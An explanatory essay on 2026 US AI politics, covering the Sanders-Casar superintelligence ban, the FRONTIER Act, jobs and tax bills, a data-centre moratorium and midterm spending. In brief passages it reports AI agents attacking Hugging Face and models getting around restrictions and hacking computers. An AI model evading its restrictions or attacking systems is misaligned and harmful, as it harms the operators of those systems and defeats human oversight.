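Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, made the most drastic proposal on 3 September, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He unveiled the bill on 23 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

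The sponsors have described the ban in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. The press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a ban only on systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An AI as good as a competent accountant, lawyer and programmer might be legal under the second description but would be illegal under the first, which would therefore protect many office jobs.

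The bill would also prohibit "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. Chatbots can already write a convincing lie when someone asks for one, so the scope of the ban would depend heavily on how strictly the department interpreted that phrase.

A more moderate bill, the FRONTIER Act, has sponsors from both parties. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced it in June, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The bill would require developers to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, plans to push a separate bill that would require companies to keep the technical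 ability to shut down their systems.

The accord is the only one of these federal measures already in effect, but it is not legally binding. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed it with Trump in September. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), it consists largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, though it leaves room for later regulation.

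New York, California and the European Union have binding rules on AI safety. In September, California's governor ordered officials to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European governments agreed to these rules before the incidents of 2026, so a binding law can pass without a dramatic accident.

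### Measures for workers

Several of the bills about jobs would only collect information. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would make large companies and federal agencies report every quarter on layoffs and other job losses due to AI. The Labor Department would then publish a report for Congress and the public (Maruccia, *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is*).

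Warner also has a gentler bill with the Republican Ted Budd. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports that it would set up a government database on the workforce. Companies could decline to contribute, and officials could not draw an adverse conclusion from a refusal. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill, and they have little reason not to, since a company could withhold embarrassing figures. The data would be more useful if companies were required to contribute.

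Even compulsory reports would depend on employers' unreliable explanations for layoffs, and a company that feared a tax or a boycott might play down AI's role. Anton Leicht told ChinaTalk that AI companies hold much of the best evidence, because they can see whether customers are handing whole jobs to AI or using it for particular tasks. He thinks governments need access to those data. The data would also help people worried about loss of control, because a rise in the number of whole jobs AI can do is evidence about its capabilities. Layoff reports provide similar evidence, but later and less reliably.

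Other bills would spend money. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax large technology companies and put the proceeds into an "AI Horizon Fund" for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. His Senate office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists endorsements from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, two large unions. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October that would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. Wyden's bill would cost little if the displacement never came, so a senator could vote for it without believing Amodei's forecast.

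CBS News also reports that Casar and two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, have proposed taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process and developers commonly charge for. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and AI infrastructure. Leicht prefers corporate income tax to a token tax but agrees that the present tax system favours machines. Suppose an analyst earns $60,000. Her employer also pays payroll tax of 7.65%, or $4,590, so she costs $64,590. An AI service that did the same work for $62,000 would cost more than her salary but less than employing her.

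Taxes on AI could make it harder to slow AI down. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The stock would go into a public fund, which his office valued at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If Congress then banned superintelligence, those shares would probably lose much of their value, and people who had come to rely on the fund would have a reason to oppose the ban. A tax on AI tokens would create the same problem on a smaller scale, because the government would collect more when companies used more AI.

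Workers have won more through contracts and state law than through Congress. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, studios agreed not to use generative AI to replace writers, and actors gained control over digital copies of themselves. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) describes an arbitration case that forced Politico's owner to shut down two error-prone AI tools in May 2026. Three states now make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Union contracts can save jobs, which disclosure alone does not, but most of the office workers now at risk don't have a union.

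### A moratorium for both

Sanders and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill on 25 March 2026 that was explicitly about both worries. The press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), warns of a global race to be first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs, or first to build an AI that "destroys the planet". The bill's full text, which his office published as *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens by listing ten warnings or plans from experts and industry leaders. Six concern jobs, including Amodei's forecast about entry-level office work. Only Hinton's warning gives a probability that AI will wipe people out.

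The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and include policies to prevent job displacement and share AI's wealth. They would also have to ensure that new data centres created union jobs and didn't raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. Even then, construction could resume only if one of the new laws expressly ended the moratorium.

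Each group in the coalition would get something, and none could easily make a separate deal for its own demand. A senator who cared only about extinction might be happy to end the moratorium once the government was testing models, but under the bill she would also have to wait for agreement on wages and power bills. This could give workers bargaining power, but it could also keep construction halted for years over a dispute unrelated to safety.

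The moratorium would bear on both worries by limiting the computing power developers need to train much larger models. It wouldn't stop them from training models in the data centres they already have, or employers from replacing people with existing AI. Companies could also try to build abroad, so the sponsors included a ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which is probably nearly every country at present.

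Of the measures in the table, only those that slow frontier training could substantially help with both worries. Kelly's training fund and the FRONTIER Act's audits would each address only one.

### An alliance with different demands

Sanders has tried to gather these groups behind him. In April 2026 he appeared with the leaders of several of the country's biggest unions. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, calling the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wanted workers to get a fair share of the profits, and has been pressing for a 32-hour week. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' federation wanted a human in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". Fain's demand for a shorter week could make sense even if AI kept getting more capable, since higher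 productivity could make up for the lost hours.

The alliance looked broader on 15 September, when Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, headlined a conference in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Common Dreams reports that researchers, industry insiders, watchdogs and lawmakers there called for a much stronger response to AI. Sanders blamed both parties, saying Congress had been "asleep at the wheel".

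It is much less clear that the members want the same laws. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes several disputes. Some people on the left think AI companies exaggerate how quickly the technology is advancing, while safety advocates worry because they think it is advancing quickly. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labour, said Sanders's remarks about existential risk had been "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He also doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO would have a clear answer if asked what AI policy the federation wanted.

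Opponents of data centres are a third group. They most often complain about water, but some safety advocates think campaigners greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use, and Understanding AI agrees. Residents who defeat a project may also lose interest afterwards. One developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar project a hundred miles to the north.

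Some of these disputes have reached elections. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Foushee. A group linked to Public First, which campaigns for AI safety rules, spent more than $1.6 million supporting Foushee, who narrowly won. Despite the bitter primary, she now appears beside Sanders's ally Casar on the token tax.

Safety groups are also divided over the superintelligence ban, the bill that goes furthest to address extinction risk. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors but didn't endorse the bill, and its head, Brendan Steinhauser, called for "a more measured approach". He had been more enthusiastic about a modest employment measure, Warner and Budd's jobs database.

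### China, growth and campaign money

Opponents of a pause mainly argue that China would carry on, so Americans would give up AI's benefits and still face any danger from Chinese systems. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that he won't stifle something that "will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". AP reports that he also regards AI as an engine of the stock market.

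Sanders's answer to competition with China is a treaty. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes him comparing the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but American companies would have to stop before China had agreed to anything. That is a serious weakness in a permanent ban, but it matters less for a short pause, especially since Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot". If the lead were nine months (an invented figure), a six-month pause would leave three, provided China got no faster. Incident reporting and shutdown switches would take hardly any time, so competition with China is a poor reason to reject them.

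Critics also point to the benefits people would lose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat supported by industry money, said AI could cure cancer but also that it could "destroy our kids". Casar talks about medical breakthroughs too, and says his bill wouldn't pause all AI. A pause on advanced models could delay a cure only if existing models weren't enough for medical researchers.

The industry has spent heavily on elections, on both sides of the debate over regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports spending by two networks of political groups. Leading the Future, whose backers include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, with funding from Amodei and other safety advocates, spent more than $63 million.

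| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so the percentages make it look more effective than it was. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers competitive races and includes money from cryptocurrency companies. The side backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost nine of the first twelve such races called by news organisations. The industries' groups had put $74.7 million into the losing campaigns and $28.3 million into the winning ones.

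Money didn't decide the most prominent contest either. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a House primary in June. He lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The industry won, but OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation.

These donations can still influence laws. A bill has to pass both houses and get past the president, so an industry that wants no new law needs allies at only one of those stages. But Republicans had other reasons to oppose regulation, including Trump's views, and the spending figures don't measure how many votes the money changed.

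### What companies have done themselves

Company heads have mostly promised to be cautious only if others are too. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Such promises are easy to make, but they help a government that wants to regulate, because a law applying to every company would meet half of the condition. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry nevertheless oppose a mandatory American pause unless there is an international agreement.

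OpenAI's two-week halt in August went further than a promise, and letting in the outside evaluators Amodei called for in September would too. Casar objects that no other industry is allowed to set safety rules based on its own tolerance for risk.

The labs have responded to job loss mainly with research and advice. Anthropic's economic scenarios and policy recommendations may help governments prepare, but they don't oblige Anthropic to sell less software to companies that are replacing their staff. Labs can pause a training run without upsetting customers, but refusing to automate work would mean turning away business they want.

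### What caused what

The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei forecasts heavy losses of entry-level office jobs |
| Autumn 2025 | Hawley and Warner introduce their layoff-reporting bill |
| 25 March 2026 | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announce the data-centre moratorium |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 3 September | Sanders announces the superintelligence ban |
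| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 9 September | Data for Progress publishes a poll on the ban |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil the text of the bill |
| Late September | Company heads sign the accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

Coxon's warning can't have prompted the ban, because Sanders had announced it five days earlier. A Data for Progress poll taken after the warning may have encouraged the sponsors, but it doesn't explain why they proposed the ban. Common Dreams reports that 68% of the more than 1,300 likely voters polled supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63% were in favour.

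The attack on Hugging Face is a more likely explanation for the shift from jobs to catastrophe. Sanders and Casar's press release for the bill said that "over the past few months" people had learned that AI models could get around restrictions and hack into computers. It didn't mention jobs, which had dominated the warnings in the March moratorium. Sanders was already talking about human survival in March, so the attack probably mattered because it made catastrophe the easier case to put to colleagues.

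Forecasts of job losses seem to have mattered at least as much as actual layoffs in prompting the jobs bills, and the moratorium bill quotes several forecasts. Employers cited AI for 142,393 American job cuts from January to November 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported by Giella. That was 2.6 times as many as in the same months of 2025. But the firm described November as a return "after three quiet months", and during those months Kelly's staff were collecting endorsements and Wyden introduced his bill. The first Hawley-Warner bill came earlier still, when the total for 2025 was below 55,000.

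Hawley and Warner sponsored a bill within months of Amodei's forecast, and later sponsors could cite figures from employers' announcements. Yet the federal government has moved slowly on jobs. Garekar suggests the losses are too scattered to have the political effect of a factory closure, which can devastate a whole town at once. Leicht thinks even a small, concentrated wave of unemployment could change this, particularly if it hit one industry or region quickly.

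Campaigners can easily claim too much credit. In September 2025 two protesters went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office, demanding that the company promise to stop releasing models if every other company did. Four months later a journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause that all the other companies joined, and he replied "I think so". One of the strikers, Michaël Trazzi, considers the protest a success. The protest may have made a journalist more likely to ask the question, but it's hard to know whether Hassabis would have answered differently a year earlier.

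Several binding measures had little to do with either worry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. By limiting Chinese computing power, the rule could slow frontier training in China, as people worried about extinction want, but officials adopted it because of rivalry with China.

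More than 100 communities had imposed moratoriums on data centres by March, and 43 cities voted for restrictions on election day. In 2025, companies cancelled over 25 projects after local opposition, about 40% of those that faced opposition. Some opponents worried about AI taking over the world or taking their children's jobs, but far more talked about water, noise and power bills.

The two worries have changed what politicians talk about much more than what the law requires. This may be because legislation usually takes longer than a few months, or because voters' support is too shallow to overcome organised opposition. A useful test will be whether the new Congress passes any compulsory safety rule in 2027, when memories of the attack have faded but Democrats have the votes to bring bills to the floor.

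### The next Congress

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, power bills and children's safety, whereas Leicht had expected politicians to keep fairly quiet about AI in the midterms and then feel they had to act in 2027. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat who won his Senate race in Georgia, also spoke on election night of technology executives building bunkers while warning of human extinction. After the results, Casar was still combining the two worries, saying the new House majority must protect "Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires".

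The second part of the prediction looks more promising. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan a large number of bills on AI and data centres from January. Appealing to rivalry with China also seems to persuade voters less than it did. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" hadn't resonated in places where the party needed it to.

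But Democrats can't pass most laws alone. They will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If they all vote together, they still need Republican help:

| Task | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcome a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

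Senate rules make the measures about jobs easier to pass. Under a procedure called budget reconciliation, senators can pass taxes and spending with a simple majority, so Kelly's tax and training fund might avoid a filibuster. Audits, shutdown switches and bans on superintelligence are regulation, which generally doesn't qualify. Trump could veto either kind of bill.

Both parties have worked together on energy. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct regulators to protect households from the cost of powering data centres. The bill still needs a final vote. No bill about extinction or job loss has advanced as far, perhaps because a senator can promise to hold down electricity prices without deciding how dangerous AI is or how many jobs it will eliminate.

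Safety rules have some Republican support too. In November, House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation that plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because states had begun to legislate aggressively.

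Other campaigners go further and want to halt all frontier AI development. In early December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign for this, costing at least $1 million and modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. But Congress would have to pass the pause first, and with Trump opposed, that would probably take more Republican votes than passing the laws themselves.

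The FRONTIER Act may be the first real test. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting it to cover more incidents and to require audits when AI systems do much of the work of building new models. Her version would do more about loss of control, and federal law would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill will still need support from four Republican senators, and he was one of the best people to find them.
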